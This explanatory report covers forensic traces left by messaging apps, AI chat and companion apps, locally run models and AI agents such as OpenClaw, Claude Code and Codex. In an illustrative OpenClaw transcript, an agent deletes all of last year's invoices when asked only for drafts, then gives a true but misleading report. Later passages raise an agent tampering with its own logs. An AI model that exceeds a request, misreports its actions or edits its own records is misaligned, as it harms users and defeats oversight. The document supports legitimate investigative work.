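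Telegram gave authorities data on 22,777 users in the first three months of 2025, up from 5,826 in the same period of 2024, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Telegram’s growing mountain of data requests* explains that a Human Rights Watch technologist compiled the figures from reports by Telegram's own transparency bot. Telegram may have become more willing to comply, authorities may have made more requests, or both, and the figures don't separate these causes.

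| Service | Message content held by the company | Other records | Demand needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | None it can read | Account creation time, last connection date | Subpoena |
| WhatsApp | Undelivered messages it cannot read, for up to 30 days | Subscriber data, IP address, blocked numbers, contacts, groups | Subpoena for subscriber data and IP address, 2703(d) order for blocked numbers, warrant for contacts and groups |
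| iMessage | None it can read, apart from backups | Connection logs and capability queries, for up to 25 days | Subpoena for connection logs, 2703(d) order for queries |
| Telegram cloud chat | Full chats, with keys split between locations | IP address, phone number, devices, username changes | Judicial order naming a suspect, for IP address and phone number; several countries' court orders for content |
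| Telegram secret chat | None | Brief record of who wrote to whom | As for a cloud chat, for IP address and phone number |

Telegram's cloud copies last until someone deletes them or, as ConductAtlas' *Telegram Privacy Policy* records, until the account has been inactive for 18 months.

### Backups and their keys

A backup can undo the effect of end-to-end encryption, because the phone may copy its messages to a cloud service whose operator has the key.

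By default, Apple holds the keys to an iPhone's iCloud backup, which can include iMessages, text messages and data from other apps, and will provide the contents in response to a search warrant. If a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, which Apple introduced in late 2022, the keys to the backup stay on the user's devices. Apple can then still provide iCloud email, contacts and calendars, but not the backup. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the United Kingdom in February 2025, after the government there demanded access to encrypted data.

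iMessages can also be in a different part of iCloud. If the user has turned on Messages in iCloud, which synchronises chats between devices, Apple stores them separately from the backup. When the forensic software company Magnet examined this for Magnet Forensics' *Understanding Messages in Apple’s Cloud & Processing Warrant Returns*, the message file in the backup was empty. Turning the feature off didn't put the messages back within 72 hours. An examiner who opens only the backup could therefore conclude, wrongly, that the account held no messages. The synchronised store has its own end-to-end encryption, but an ordinary iCloud backup includes a copy of the key, so Apple can open the store for anyone who uses both features without Advanced Data Protection.

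WhatsApp makes its own backups to iCloud or Google's cloud storage, but its end-to-end encryption does not cover them by default. Since 2021, users have been able to encrypt these backups with a password or a 64-digit key. If the user chooses a password, WhatsApp keeps the backup key in tamper-resistant hardware that releases it only for the correct password and locks after too many wrong guesses. In October 2025 the company added passkeys, which let a user unlock the backup with a fingerprint, face or screen lock. Neither WhatsApp nor the cloud company can open encrypted backups. But an iPhone's general iCloud backup may contain another copy of the app's data, with Apple holding the key, so investigators should check for both backups.

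Signal had no cloud backup until September 2025, when it began introducing one that users have to turn on. The phone encrypts the archive with a 64-character recovery key that Signal never receives, so the company now stores copies of some users' chats but cannot read them. An investigator may need to find where the user wrote down the key.

These settings protect only one person's copy of a chat. Someone who encrypts every backup gets little benefit if the other person in the chat leaves an ordinary iCloud backup running.

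### Push notifications

Apple and Google also hold records about other companies' apps. When a message arrives for a phone that isn't running the app, the messaging company usually asks Apple or Google to alert the phone. It identifies the phone by a push token, a code generated for that app on that device. These records are kept on servers and are separate from the phone's own notification store, which preserved Signal messages in the Prairieland case.

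A push notification token can reveal who is behind an anonymous account. Investigators who know only a username can ask the messaging company for the account's token, then ask Apple or Google which customer it belongs to. In December 2023, US senator Ron Wyden disclosed that governments were demanding push records from both companies. Apple now requires a 2703(d) order or a warrant before it will identify the Apple account linked to a token and hand over "associated records". It does not specify what those records contain or how long it keeps them. Google said after Wyden's disclosure that it also required a court order.

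A push notification may contain message text if the app's developer includes it. Signal's notifications only wake the app, which then fetches the message. Apple's or Google's records could therefore show at most that a phone received a Signal notification at a certain time, but not the sender or the text.

### What has changed since the FBI's 2021 guide

Many accounts of what messaging companies disclose still rely on an internal FBI guide to nine services, dated 7 January 2021, which Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data* made public. WhatsApp stood out in the guide because it could return pen register data every 15 minutes, while the other companies supplied older logs after a delay. WhatsApp confirmed the speed but noted that the data covered only the period after an order and contained no message text. The guide listed iCloud backups as a way to get the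 messages themselves for both iMessage and WhatsApp, as Wccftech's *WhatsApp and iMessage Hand Over the Most Info to FBI* noted.

The entries on Signal's two dates and Apple's 25 days of queries still match what the companies publish. The guide is out of date on backups, because it predates WhatsApp's encrypted backups and Apple's Advanced Data Protection. At the time, Rolling Stone reported that pressure from federal agencies had led Apple to abandon a plan to encrypt iCloud backups end to end. Investigators can no longer assume that Apple has the key to a backup, although it often does, since users have to turn Advanced Data Protection on.

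### One deleted message, four places to look

Suppose Ana sends Ben a WhatsApp message on Monday: "Leave the van by the river." Both have iPhones. Ana's phone backs up to iCloud on Tuesday night, without Advanced Data Protection. On Wednesday she chooses "Delete for me", and on Friday the police open an investigation.

| Source | What the police may find on Friday | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
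| Ana's phone | Fragments of the text in the database's free space or write-ahead log | New messages or a database clean-up |
| Ben's phone | The whole message, with its sender and time | Ben deleting it or resetting the phone |
| Ana's iCloud backup | The message as it was on Tuesday night | A newer backup |
| WhatsApp | Account details, IP address and contacts, but neither the message nor a record of its delivery | Ana deleting her account |

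Ben's phone is the best source if the police can get it and unlock it. The backup is the most urgent, because Ana's phone may replace it the next time the phone charges on Wi-Fi. If the police send Apple a preservation request on Friday, Apple copies what is in the account that day and keeps the copy while the police apply for a warrant. The same request to WhatsApp would preserve Ana's account details but not Monday's message. A pen register could show that she wrote to Ben again on Saturday.

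If Ana had turned on Advanced Data Protection, Apple would still have the backup but couldn't decrypt it. If she and Ben had used Signal, the message wouldn't be in her backup, because Signal keeps its chats out of iCloud backups.

In a Telegram cloud chat, either person can delete any message for both sides, however old it is, according to the Mozilla Foundation's review of the app. So Ana could have removed the message from Ben's account as well, and the police would have to look for traces on the two phones or for a copy that Ben had saved elsewhere. With iMessage, Apple's logs might show that Ana's phone looked up Ben's number on Monday, but just opening his contact card could have created the same entry.

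## What does an AI chat app leave on the user's device?

An AI chat app usually keeps only a secondary copy of a conversation on the phone, unlike WhatsApp, whose database there is usually the main copy. The AI conversation is stored on the developer's servers, and the app downloads what it needs to display. Depending on the app, examiners have found anything from complete conversations in plain text to little more than a login token.

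### ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek on phones

OpenAI released its ChatGPT app for the iPhone in May 2023, and an examiner at Dakota State University tested it within weeks for *Forensic Analysis of ChatGPT for Mobile Devices* (2023). The examiner created one conversation to keep, one to delete and a third using the same account in a browser on another iPhone. A logical extraction of the test phone, an iPhone 8, produced two files in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. They contained the titles of the first and third conversations and all the messages from both sides.

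The app's files on that phone included the third conversation, although nobody had typed it there. A prompt in the files therefore shows that someone used the account, possibly on another device.

Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis (2024) extended this work to Android and to data in the cloud. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) calls their study the first forensic analysis of the mobile app. *Ex Machina* (Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues, 2026) lists cached prompts, access tokens and network traces among the study's findings. An access token is a code that an app sends to a server so that the user doesn't have to log in each time.

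Later studies compared ChatGPT with its competitors. International Forensic Scientist Awards' *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps* (2025) is a short summary of what appears to be a study by Tyagi, Gong and Karabiyik. It reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot kept conversation histories in plain text on both iPhones and Android phones, while Google's Gemini kept its conversations and images in the cloud. "Plain text" here means that the apps did not encrypt the files themselves, though the phone's encryption still protects them. The summary gives no app versions or extraction methods, so its findings are hard to apply to a particular phone.

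In *Conversational AI forensics*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as case studies for a general method of collecting evidence. The differences between the other three apps are a good reason not to assume that Claude's app stores chats the way ChatGPT's does, so an examiner would need to test the version on the seized phone.

Campbell and Girouard, in *Forensic Analysis and Security Implications of DeepSeek*, tested the Chinese assistant in early 2025 on an iPhone 14 Pro Max, a Samsung Galaxy A32 and a Windows laptop. Both phone apps kept conversations in unencrypted databases, including conversations from the other devices. A second database held the account's user ID, email address and phone number. *Can Investigators Rely on DeepSeek Artifacts from Mobile Devices?*, a Purdue University poster by Gong (2025), lists communication history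 for the iPhone but "N/A" for Android, without explaining why. A different app version or a shallower extraction could account for the "N/A" entry, so it isn't strong evidence against the Android database that Campbell and Girouard describe in detail.

### ChatGPT on a Windows computer

The Windows app that examiners tested in 2025 was essentially a website running inside its own browser, and it left browser-like files. In *David Cowen Sunday Funday Challenge*, the forensic blogger ogmini (2025) found both sides of the test chats in LevelDB, a type of database Chrome uses for websites' data, and needed no key to read them. According to TLP - The Digital Forensics Podcast's *AI Chat Forensics*, ChatGPT's Mac app also used to store chats in plain text.

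Recovering an uploaded file took an extra step because the chat database recorded only a reference to it. When ogmini gave ChatGPT a screenshot, searching for that reference led to the app's cache, which held the image and its original file name. The cached address belonged to OpenAI's file server, which indicates that the upload had arrived there. The cache and the Edge browser history together gave a timeline of the login, from the app's launch at 9:58:05 to its start page at 9:59:24. The tests did not cover voice mode or temporary chats, so they don't show whether the app kept any recordings.

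Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, simulated a criminal who used the app to write a deceptive bank email, alter an image of a credit card and change an employee's record. They copied the computer's working memory and disk, captured its network traffic and exported the account's data. According to the abstract, traces survive "even after deletion", but the paper uses "deletion" both for deleting chats, which the methods section describes, and for removing the app. In the memory test it reports, the team removed the app without restarting the computer and found the text of the bank email in memory both before and after. This is useful to an examiner who reaches a computer while it is still running, but it doesn't establish that a chat deleted inside the app can be recovered from the disk.

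The Windows registry, a database of system settings, still contained references to ChatGPT after the app was removed and the computer was powered off. These references can show that someone had installed the app, but not what they asked it. The network capture recorded only addresses and connection details, and only for traffic after the capture began. The team obtained prompts, extra timestamps and account details through ChatGPT's export function, which lets users download records held by the developer. Without a working login, the team could not have obtained these records from the computer.

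### Gemini, Grok and the browser

Kim, Yoo and colleagues show in *Forensic Analysis of Data Leakage Indicators in Mobile Gemini User Content Interactions* that a phone may reveal little when the conversation is in the cloud. In a test published in December 2025, they collected Android's system log while using Gemini on a Samsung Galaxy Z Flip3 to summarise an attachment, process a Google Drive document and generate an image. One log entry gave the full path of a PDF that the phone opened. The entry for sending the question masked the number of attachments, so that entry could not confirm which file was sent with the question.

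The evidence for image generation is weaker. The researchers infer it from repeated entries by Android's graphics software, one of which reports a failure to create an image decoder. Other activity could produce such an entry. Android's log also overwrites its oldest entries as it fills, so an examiner who arrives a week later shouldn't expect to find these entries. The researchers had to use Google Takeout, which lets users export their account data, to get the prompts, replies and exact times.

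In January 2026, digital4n6withdamien's *A Forensic Look at the Grok Android App* found no conversation history left on the device by Grok, xAI's assistant. The app's files did contain the user's name, email address, X username and user ID. They also contained cached videos, whose web addresses showed whether a clip was public or generated by a user. The addresses of user-generated clips included the user ID, which helps link a clip to an account when several people have used Grok on one phone.

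The blogger also found some prompts in a database that Android uses to schedule background work. When a user asks Grok for a video, the app creates a task that records the prompt and the time of the request. A completed task can also include the name of the model that made the video. Android periodically clears finished tasks, but older versions of these records may remain in the database's write-ahead log. An examiner could therefore recover a video request from a phone that holds no trace of a long written conversation.

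Using an assistant in a browser may leave even less on the device. DSU repeated its three-conversation test in Safari on the iPhone and Chrome on a Samsung phone. Safari's history showed visits to ChatGPT at the times of the conversations, and the address included a model name. The Samsung held page thumbnails, open-tab information and the user's email address. DSU recovered no conversation text from either phone, even though the Samsung extraction covered the full file system.

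### Six companion apps

AI companion apps simulate a friend or partner, and people may tell them things they wouldn't tell a general assistant. Comeaux and colleagues tested six of these apps on a virtual Google Pixel 8 running Android 12, with full access to its files. They also intercepted the apps' network traffic, then deleted messages, conversations or accounts where the app allowed it.

| App | Conversation on the phone | Result after deletion |
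|---|---|---|
| Replika | In full, unencrypted | After account deletion, complete conversations remained in crash-report logs |
| Kindroid | Main record on a server, with encrypted local files about the character and its memory | After account deletion, no conversations recovered from phone or server |
| Character.AI | None, only login and device data | Deleted messages no longer came back from the server; account deletion removed the local login data |
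| Linky.AI | In full, readable, with separate files for each character | After clearing a chat, the old log remained and the app started a new one |
| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | In full, unencrypted | After clearing a chat, its text remained in the write-ahead log |

Kindroid's encryption was easy to get past because the password was the user's ID, which was also on the phone. To get the app's conversations, the researchers copied a token from the phone and used it to request the full history from the server. They did the same with Character.AI, whose server also returned location data such as the city and coordinates. Collecting records from a company's server in this way may require different legal authority from searching the phone.

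The paper concludes that all the apps with local storage kept deleted data on the device, even after account deletion. Its results support the claim about account deletion only for Replika. Linky.AI had no in-app way to delete an account, and the results for Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI cover only cleared conversations and app data. The virtual phone also gave the researchers access that an examiner with a locked phone may not have.

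The general-purpose apps left less after deletion. DSU found nothing of the deleted ChatGPT conversation on the iPhone, although its logical extraction may have missed traces that a full copy would include. After DSU removed the whole app, it found only the app's name, in a system database. Campbell and Girouard could not find their deleted DeepSeek chats in either phone's database, but a cache file on the iPhone still held the assistant's last reply from one of them.

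### Stale copies and missing chats

A cached copy of a conversation can be incomplete. The file containing that last reply from DeepSeek didn't include the user's message that prompted it. Apps keep caches to load quickly, and the latest part of a conversation can be enough for that. An examiner who finds one reply can't tell from the cache alone how many messages came before it.

A copy can also be out of date. In DSU's test, the iPhone received the third conversation because the examiner opened the app after creating the chat elsewhere. Had the app stayed closed, the phone would probably have lacked it. This delay could also preserve evidence. If someone deletes a chat on a laptop while their phone is offline, the phone may keep its copy until it reconnects, much as a phone in a Faraday bag can keep a WhatsApp message that the sender has deleted for everyone. DSU did not test this, but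 the possibility is a good reason to isolate the phone before opening an AI app.

Finding no chat on a device is weak evidence that none took place. The user may have deleted it, used a browser or another account, or removed the app. With Gemini or Grok, the phone may never have held the conversation. Browser history and login records can show that someone used the service at a particular time, but an investigator would need another device or the developer's records to establish what they discussed.

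### What is missing even from a full chat

Even a complete copy of the messages leaves out much of what was in the model's context window. With a cloud assistant, the developer's server normally adds the system prompt after the user's message has left the device, and the app doesn't need a copy to display the conversation. The server can also search the web, open a document or run code without sending the app everything it retrieved. This fits the gaps in recorded reasoning and actions that Gruber and Hilgert noted for the ChatGPT mobile app.

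When Gemini worked with a document in Google Drive, Kim and colleagues saw Google's synchronisation software start on the phone, but no direct requests to Drive. They suggest that Gemini used a session that Android had already set up. An investigator could not tell from the phone's log which passages of the document the model had read. If Gemini had missed a warning in the document, the investigator would have needed other records to find out whether that text ever reached the model.

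Companion apps store somewhat more of this material. Kindroid's local files included the character's backstory, its memory of the user and instructions on how to communicate. Replika's database held a table of facts about the user and, for some messages, what Comeaux and colleagues call the bot's "internal thoughts". These records may explain an odd reply, but they are not a complete record of what the model received. A fact in the memory table today may have been added after the conversation, and even if it was already there, the app may not have included it in that request.

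### Models that run on the device

Some people connect a chat program on their own computer to a cloud model with an API key, a code that identifies a customer to the developer's service. Jeong and colleagues explain that these programs usually keep the history on the computer and resend it with each request. The conversation is separate from the chats in the user's web account, so an export of the user's ChatGPT account would probably miss it, although the developer may keep some logs of the requests.

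If the model runs on the user's computer, no developer holds the conversation. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three popular programs for running models locally on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. llama.cpp is a basic engine that users operate by typing commands. Ollama runs a similar engine as a background service, and LM Studio adds a chat window. Murtuza ran ten scripted prompts in each program, shut the computers down and searched the disks.

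LM Studio had saved all ten prompts and their responses in readable files, with times, settings and the model's name. Ollama's history file had all the prompts typed at the command line but no responses, and it did not record prompts sent from other programs. With llama.cpp, Murtuza could recover prompts if the user had included them in the command that started the program, because the operating system's command history kept them. In llama.cpp's interactive mode, where the user types prompts after the program has started, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk.

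These programs can also leave records that cloud apps do not. LM Studio's saved settings can include the system prompt, and its folders can contain uploaded documents or text extracted from them, sometimes even after the user has deleted the chat. Ollama keeps a list of hashes for each model's files, so an examiner can identify exactly which model was on the computer. However, LM Studio does not automatically save the exact text the model receives, which can differ from what the user typed because the program first puts the prompt into a template. A live log shows the final text, but it disappears unless the user sends it to a file.

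A device's working memory may still hold a conversation that the app never saved to disk. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, begins with IRIS, an Android app that runs models offline and saves no chats to storage. Pressing "new chat" removed the old conversation from the screen and discarded the app's pointer to the data, but did not erase the data from memory.

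Their tool, ORISA, looks there for the sequence of tokens and the key-value cache. Tokens are the numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model, and the cache stores intermediate calculations about earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to repeat them. ORISA first finds the matching model file on the phone, because the same number can represent different text in different models. It then searches memory for runs of valid token numbers and translates them back into text. Markers in the sequence separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies.

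Across 60 test sessions with ten Android apps and three types of model, ORISA recovered every token still in the active context window, plus an average of 32.6% more from earlier text that had dropped out of the window. The app must still be running when investigators seize the phone, and they need a way to copy its memory. A restart or a later conversation can destroy the evidence.

ORISA can also load the recovered data into a new session, so an investigator can question the model about the old chat. Xu and colleagues argue that the answers can be credible evidence because a session with the same context window responds as the original did. That seems to overstate how reliable the answers are. The recovered tokens record what the user and model wrote, but an answer to an investigator is new text and can misdescribe the old conversation.

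## What does an AI agent leave on the machine where it runs?

An agent that works on the user's own computer needs a record of the commands it has requested and their results, because the model uses that record to choose its next step. Much of the record ends up on the disk, so an examiner can often recover the agent's actions as well as the conversation, which is rarely possible with a chat app.

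Gruber and Hilgert describe their study of OpenClaw as the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant. Users install OpenClaw on a computer or a rented server and message it through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A program called the gateway runs continuously on that machine, passes each message to a language model and carries out the commands the model returns.

### Comparing the disk before and after

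The two researchers read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine running Debian 13, a version of Linux, and copied its disk. They carried out one action at a time, such as installing OpenClaw (version 2026.2.2-3), sending it a voice message, adding a calendar event or having it start a helper agent, and copied the disk again after each one.

A script compared each copy with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed in name, content or timestamps. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes on its own, then checked the contents of the remaining files against what they had typed. Murtuza compared disk images in the same way to study programs that run models locally. The method ties a file to an action because little else happens between copies.

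Gruber and Hilgert examined only the disk, not working memory or network traffic, and they didn't test how long the traces last. OpenClaw was changing quickly while they studied it, so an examiner with a later version should expect some files to have moved.

Nearly all the useful files were in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home directory. The richest were the session transcripts.

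### A transcript, line by line

OpenClaw saves each session as a text file in which every line is a separate record. Suppose a user asks the assistant over Telegram to delete last year's draft invoices, and the assistant deletes all of last year's invoices. Simplified, the file might contain these records:

| Line | Kind of record | Contents | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session header | Start time and working folder | Session s1 |
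| 2 | User message | The request about drafts, with the sender's Telegram details | Record m1 |
| 3 | Assistant message | A tool call with a command that deletes the folder "invoices-2025" | Record m2, parent m1, call c7 |
| 4 | Tool result | No error, exit code 0, 40 milliseconds | Record m3, parent m2, call c7 |
| 5 | Assistant message | A statement that the drafts are gone | Record m4, parent m3 |

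Each record includes a reference to its parent, so an examiner can follow the order of events even if the timestamps are close together. The examiner also needs the call identifier, c7, because one assistant message can contain several tool calls.

In this example, lines 2 and 3 show that the command went further than the request. Line 4 shows that the command finished without reporting an error, but it does not list the files the folder held, so the examiner would need a backup or file system traces to establish what the user lost. Line 5 is true but misleading, and may be all the user saw.

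The Telegram details in line 2 can include a display name, a username and a numeric ID. They matter if several people can message the same assistant, because the account that sent an instruction may not belong to the assistant's owner.

Line 3 may also contain a reasoning trace. OpenClaw stores only what the model's provider returns. For some models this is the full text, but for others, including Claude and Gemini, it is a summary with an encrypted version that the examiner cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, although a reasoning trace is weak evidence by itself.

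OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs in a separate temporary folder. The logs record the start and end of tool calls with the same identifiers as the transcript. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

### Tracing an action that has no request before it

An assistant that runs all day can act while its owner is asleep. If a transcript shows that it sent an email at three in the morning with no user message before it, the examiner has to find out whether a scheduled task was the cause.

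OpenClaw keeps a list of scheduled tasks, with the timing and instructions for each, and a separate file with the times and outcomes of each task's runs. If a task is set to run in the main session, the software inserts an event into that session's transcript. Otherwise the task runs in its own session, and the examiner has to look for a separate transcript that carries the task's identifier. The examiner can then search older transcripts for the tool call that created the task and the user message before it, which may show that an email the agent seemed to send unprompted came from a request made weeks earlier.

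Subagent transcripts are easier to misread. A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, with its own session and transcript. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions, but OpenClaw labels them as a user message, the same label it gives a message from a person. An examiner who opened only the subagent's transcript could wrongly conclude that the owner had ordered the action.

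The examiner can correct this using the main agent's transcript, which contains the tool call that started the subagent, including the instructions and the new session's identifier. OpenClaw's session index may also name the parent session. With both transcripts, the examiner can trace an action from the subagent's command back to the main agent's instructions and then to whatever the owner wrote.

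### How long OpenClaw's records last

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, a limit fixed in its code, but only when the logging system starts or its settings change. A gateway that has run for a week without a restart may therefore still have older logs, and restarting it could delete them. Some computers also clear their temporary folders when they restart. Anyone who wants to use the logs to check a transcript should copy them before restarting the gateway or the computer.

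Deleted sessions last much longer. When a user deletes one, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds ".deleted" and the time to the transcript's file name, but leaves the file in place. With this soft deletion, an examiner can still read the whole session, not just the fragments that a messaging app's database may hold after a deletion. The file name records when the session was deleted, but not who deleted it.

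OpenClaw also keeps a short list of subagents, with the task, start time and end time of each. By default, entries become due for removal 60 minutes after they are created, although some settings remove them as soon as the subagent finishes. The subagent's transcript often remains on the disk after its entry is removed.

### What the assistant knew at the time

Because OpenClaw keeps no copy of the context window, an examiner has to rebuild it from the material that went into it, some of which is in ordinary text files. MEMORY.md holds lasting notes and goes into the system prompt automatically. USER.md holds facts about the user, such as current projects. A daily log holds what the user has asked the assistant to remember, and the assistant has instructions to read the two most recent logs when a session starts.

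All of these files can change between an incident and an examination. If the assistant read or edited a file, the transcript has the tool call and its contents, and the examiner can often use them to rebuild an earlier version. OpenClaw also keeps dated backups of its settings, and the last one from before the incident shows roughly which model and permissions applied. The transcript also marks where OpenClaw replaced older parts of a long conversation with a summary, and details may have dropped out of the context window at those points.

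The transcript does not record edits made outside the assistant. Suppose someone opens MEMORY.md in a text editor, replaces a supplier's bank account number, waits for the assistant to pay an invoice and then changes the number back. The transcript would show a payment to the wrong account but not where the number came from, unless the reasoning trace mentioned the source. The file's timestamp would show when it was last edited but not what it contained before that edit.

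It can also be hard to establish what the assistant was able to do. The life-cycle model in *FALC* (2026) separates the existence of a tool, which shows what an AI system might have done, from traces of the tool's use. OpenClaw does not explicitly record which tools were available at a given moment. In the tests, its runtime logs did contain lists of tools, usually just after a run started, but those entries did not identify the session. An examiner has to match them to a session by time, before the log expires.

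### The same request, different files

When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under the same conditions, OpenClaw did not always leave the same traces. For example, when asked for a reminder, it could create a scheduled task on one run but add a line to HEARTBEAT.md, a list of things it checks periodically, on another.

The researchers give three reasons why an agent may act differently when it runs the same prompt again. The model picks its words with some randomness, so it can reason differently and choose different tools. The context window can also differ slightly between runs, because memory files and other contents have changed. Finally, a website or online service may return something different the second time.

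Settings files, stored credentials and the folder layout were the same on every run because ordinary code creates them. The reasoning traces, the order of tool calls and the assistant's notes to itself varied between runs.

This weakens a standard forensic technique. Examiners can learn what a messaging app does with a deleted chat by deleting one on a test phone. With an agent, someone may have asked for a reminder even if the list of scheduled tasks is empty, and a fresh copy given the same prompt may not do what the original did. The test may still show what the agent could do. The researchers don't report how often each outcome occurred, so nobody can use their results to estimate how likely a particular trace is.

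### Five groups of artifacts

To help examiners with other systems, Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's artifacts into five groups: how it reasons, how it is set up, what it has learned, what it communicates and what it does. They then compare OpenClaw with published findings on the ChatGPT mobile app and on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building teams of agents, which Walker and colleagues examined in 2024.

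| Group | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces or summaries, changes of model | None recovered | None, only the model version |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, personality files, credentials | Agent definitions, system prompt and model settings in scripts | App settings, account details, custom instructions, login tokens |
| Knowledge | Memory files, user profile, search database | Conversation in working memory only | Chat history, but no agent memory |
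| Communication | Messages from each channel, attachments | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploads |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, records of scheduled tasks and subagents | None recovered | Almost none |

AutoGen's gaps are more surprising than ChatGPT's because AutoGen is a true agent system. But Walker and colleagues had not looked for reasoning traces or structured records of actions, and AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging after version 0.2. The gaps therefore don't show that AutoGen left no such records.

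Every artifact from the two earlier studies fitted one of the five groups, which the researchers take as support for their scheme. This support is modest because the groups are broad, and the two that matter most for an agent, reasoning and actions, were effectively empty in both comparisons and so could not be tested.

### What coding agents keep

Coding agents leave records in those two groups. According to *Session management*, Google's guide to its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, the program saves the user's prompts, the model's responses, the input and output of every tool, and any available summaries of the model's reasoning.

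Claude Code's transcripts can also record some of the context window's contents that OpenClaw does not preserve. According to Anthropic, a transcript can include the system prompt, the descriptions of available tools, the request settings and any instruction files that the program loaded. An examiner who has one may be able to see what the model received at the start of a session instead of inferring it from files that have since changed.

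Both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a history of prompts alongside the full transcripts, and it is easy to mistake one record for the other. *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 02*, by incident responders at the security firm Intrinsec, reports that Codex's history.jsonl contains only what the user typed, while separate files, sorted by date, hold the full session. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* describes a similar split in Claude Code. An examiner who collected only the prompt history would know what the user had asked for, but not what the agent did.

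The programs differ most in how long they keep these files:

| Agent | Default lifetime on the computer | Effect of deleting a session or project |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Runtime logs 24 hours, subagent list 60 minutes | Renames the transcript and keeps it |
| Claude Code | 30 days, but no age limit for sessions from Claude Desktop or Cowork | The "purge" command deletes a project's transcripts, memory and prompt history |
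| Codex | No stated age limit | Removes the chat from the user's history |
| Gemini CLI | 30 days | Also deletes the session's plans, tool outputs and activity logs |

From version 2.1.248, Claude Code exempts Claude Desktop and Cowork transcripts from its ordinary deletion schedule. Earlier versions deleted them on that schedule, and an organisation can still impose it through its own settings. Whether a two-month-old transcript still exists may therefore depend on the version on the machine. r3nzsec notes in *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* that the desktop app also keeps small session files of its own, which link to the transcripts in Claude Code's folder.

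Codex users can cap the size of the history file, and the program then deletes the oldest entries, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The cap applies to the prompt history, so the full session files may remain after older prompts are deleted. Users can also stop Codex from saving local history, and Claude Code has a similar option. A missing transcript may therefore result from a setting that someone chose long before the incident.

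Some copies of a conversation can survive a deliberate clean-up. For example, Claude Code's "heapdump" command saves the program's working memory to a file for troubleshooting. That file contains the full conversation and any passwords the program held, and Anthropic warns that neither the automatic clean-up nor the purge command removes it.

The agents run their own clean-up, so starting one after an incident to see what it did can delete the evidence. An examiner should copy the folder first and read the copy.

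It is less clear where ChatGPT's newer desktop app, which includes Codex, stores conversations. Fortune (2026) reported in August, citing OpenAI, that the app stores them on the user's computer by default and in the cloud only if the user chooses. But according to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, signed-in users' chats stay in their account until they delete them. The two sources may describe different types of chat, or the product may have changed. An investigator should check both the computer and the account.

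### What AI browsers leave

An AI browser has a built-in assistant that can read web pages and, in some products, click and type for the user. The browser keeps a browsing history like any other, but an entry may not show whether the user or the assistant opened the page.

The user's instructions to an agent are often stored somewhere other than the machine where it runs. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) examined Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Browser profiles, cookies and browsing data were on the user's machine, while the chats and agent sessions were on Perplexity's servers. A seized laptop could show that Comet had visited a bank's website without showing what the user had asked it to do there.

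Assistants built into mainstream browsers may leave more behind. For Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, the forensics blogger Fortuna points examiners to the databases and caches that browsers keep for websites, and to the files used to reopen tabs after a crash. Those files can preserve the last contents of the assistant's side panel. Fragments can also survive after a user clears browsing data, much as deleted rows do in SQLite. The article does not describe a controlled before-and-after test, so its list can help examiners decide where to look but is weaker evidence of what they will find.

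These products are also short-lived. OpenAI scheduled its AI browser, Atlas, to stop working on 9 August 2026 (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Browsing history, which was separate from ChatGPT conversations, did not move automatically to a new browser. For an incident in early 2026, the old Atlas folder may hold the only record of the pages the assistant visited.

A newer ChatGPT feature for Macs, Computer History, records the user instead of the agent. It logs clicks, typed text and switches between apps, and the raw data stays on the computer for up to 48 hours, according to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*. In researchers' tests, two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 entries. ChatGPT turns this activity into memory files and stores them as unencrypted text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*. If the feature was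 on, those records might show what the user was doing while an agent acted.

### When the agent runs in the developer's cloud

With a cloud agent such as Claude Code on the web, an examiner can't rely on a local transcript if the developer's copy disappears. Anthropic says that deleting a web session permanently removes its event data, whereas OpenClaw only renames the transcript file when a session is deleted.

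Customers may also have less control over how long the record lasts. Organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can set retention periods for chats and projects, but not for features that run Claude Code in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. A cloud session that Claude started from a chat disappears with that chat. Google's cloud-based Deep Research agent deletes its session data after seven days, or sooner if the customer asks, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A session on Google's local agent lasts 30 days by default.

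When Claude Code runs on the web, a proxy outside the agent's virtual machine logs its outbound traffic. The agent should find that log much harder to tamper with than a file in its own home folder, which gives an investigator one advantage in the cloud.

### An agent that can edit its own record

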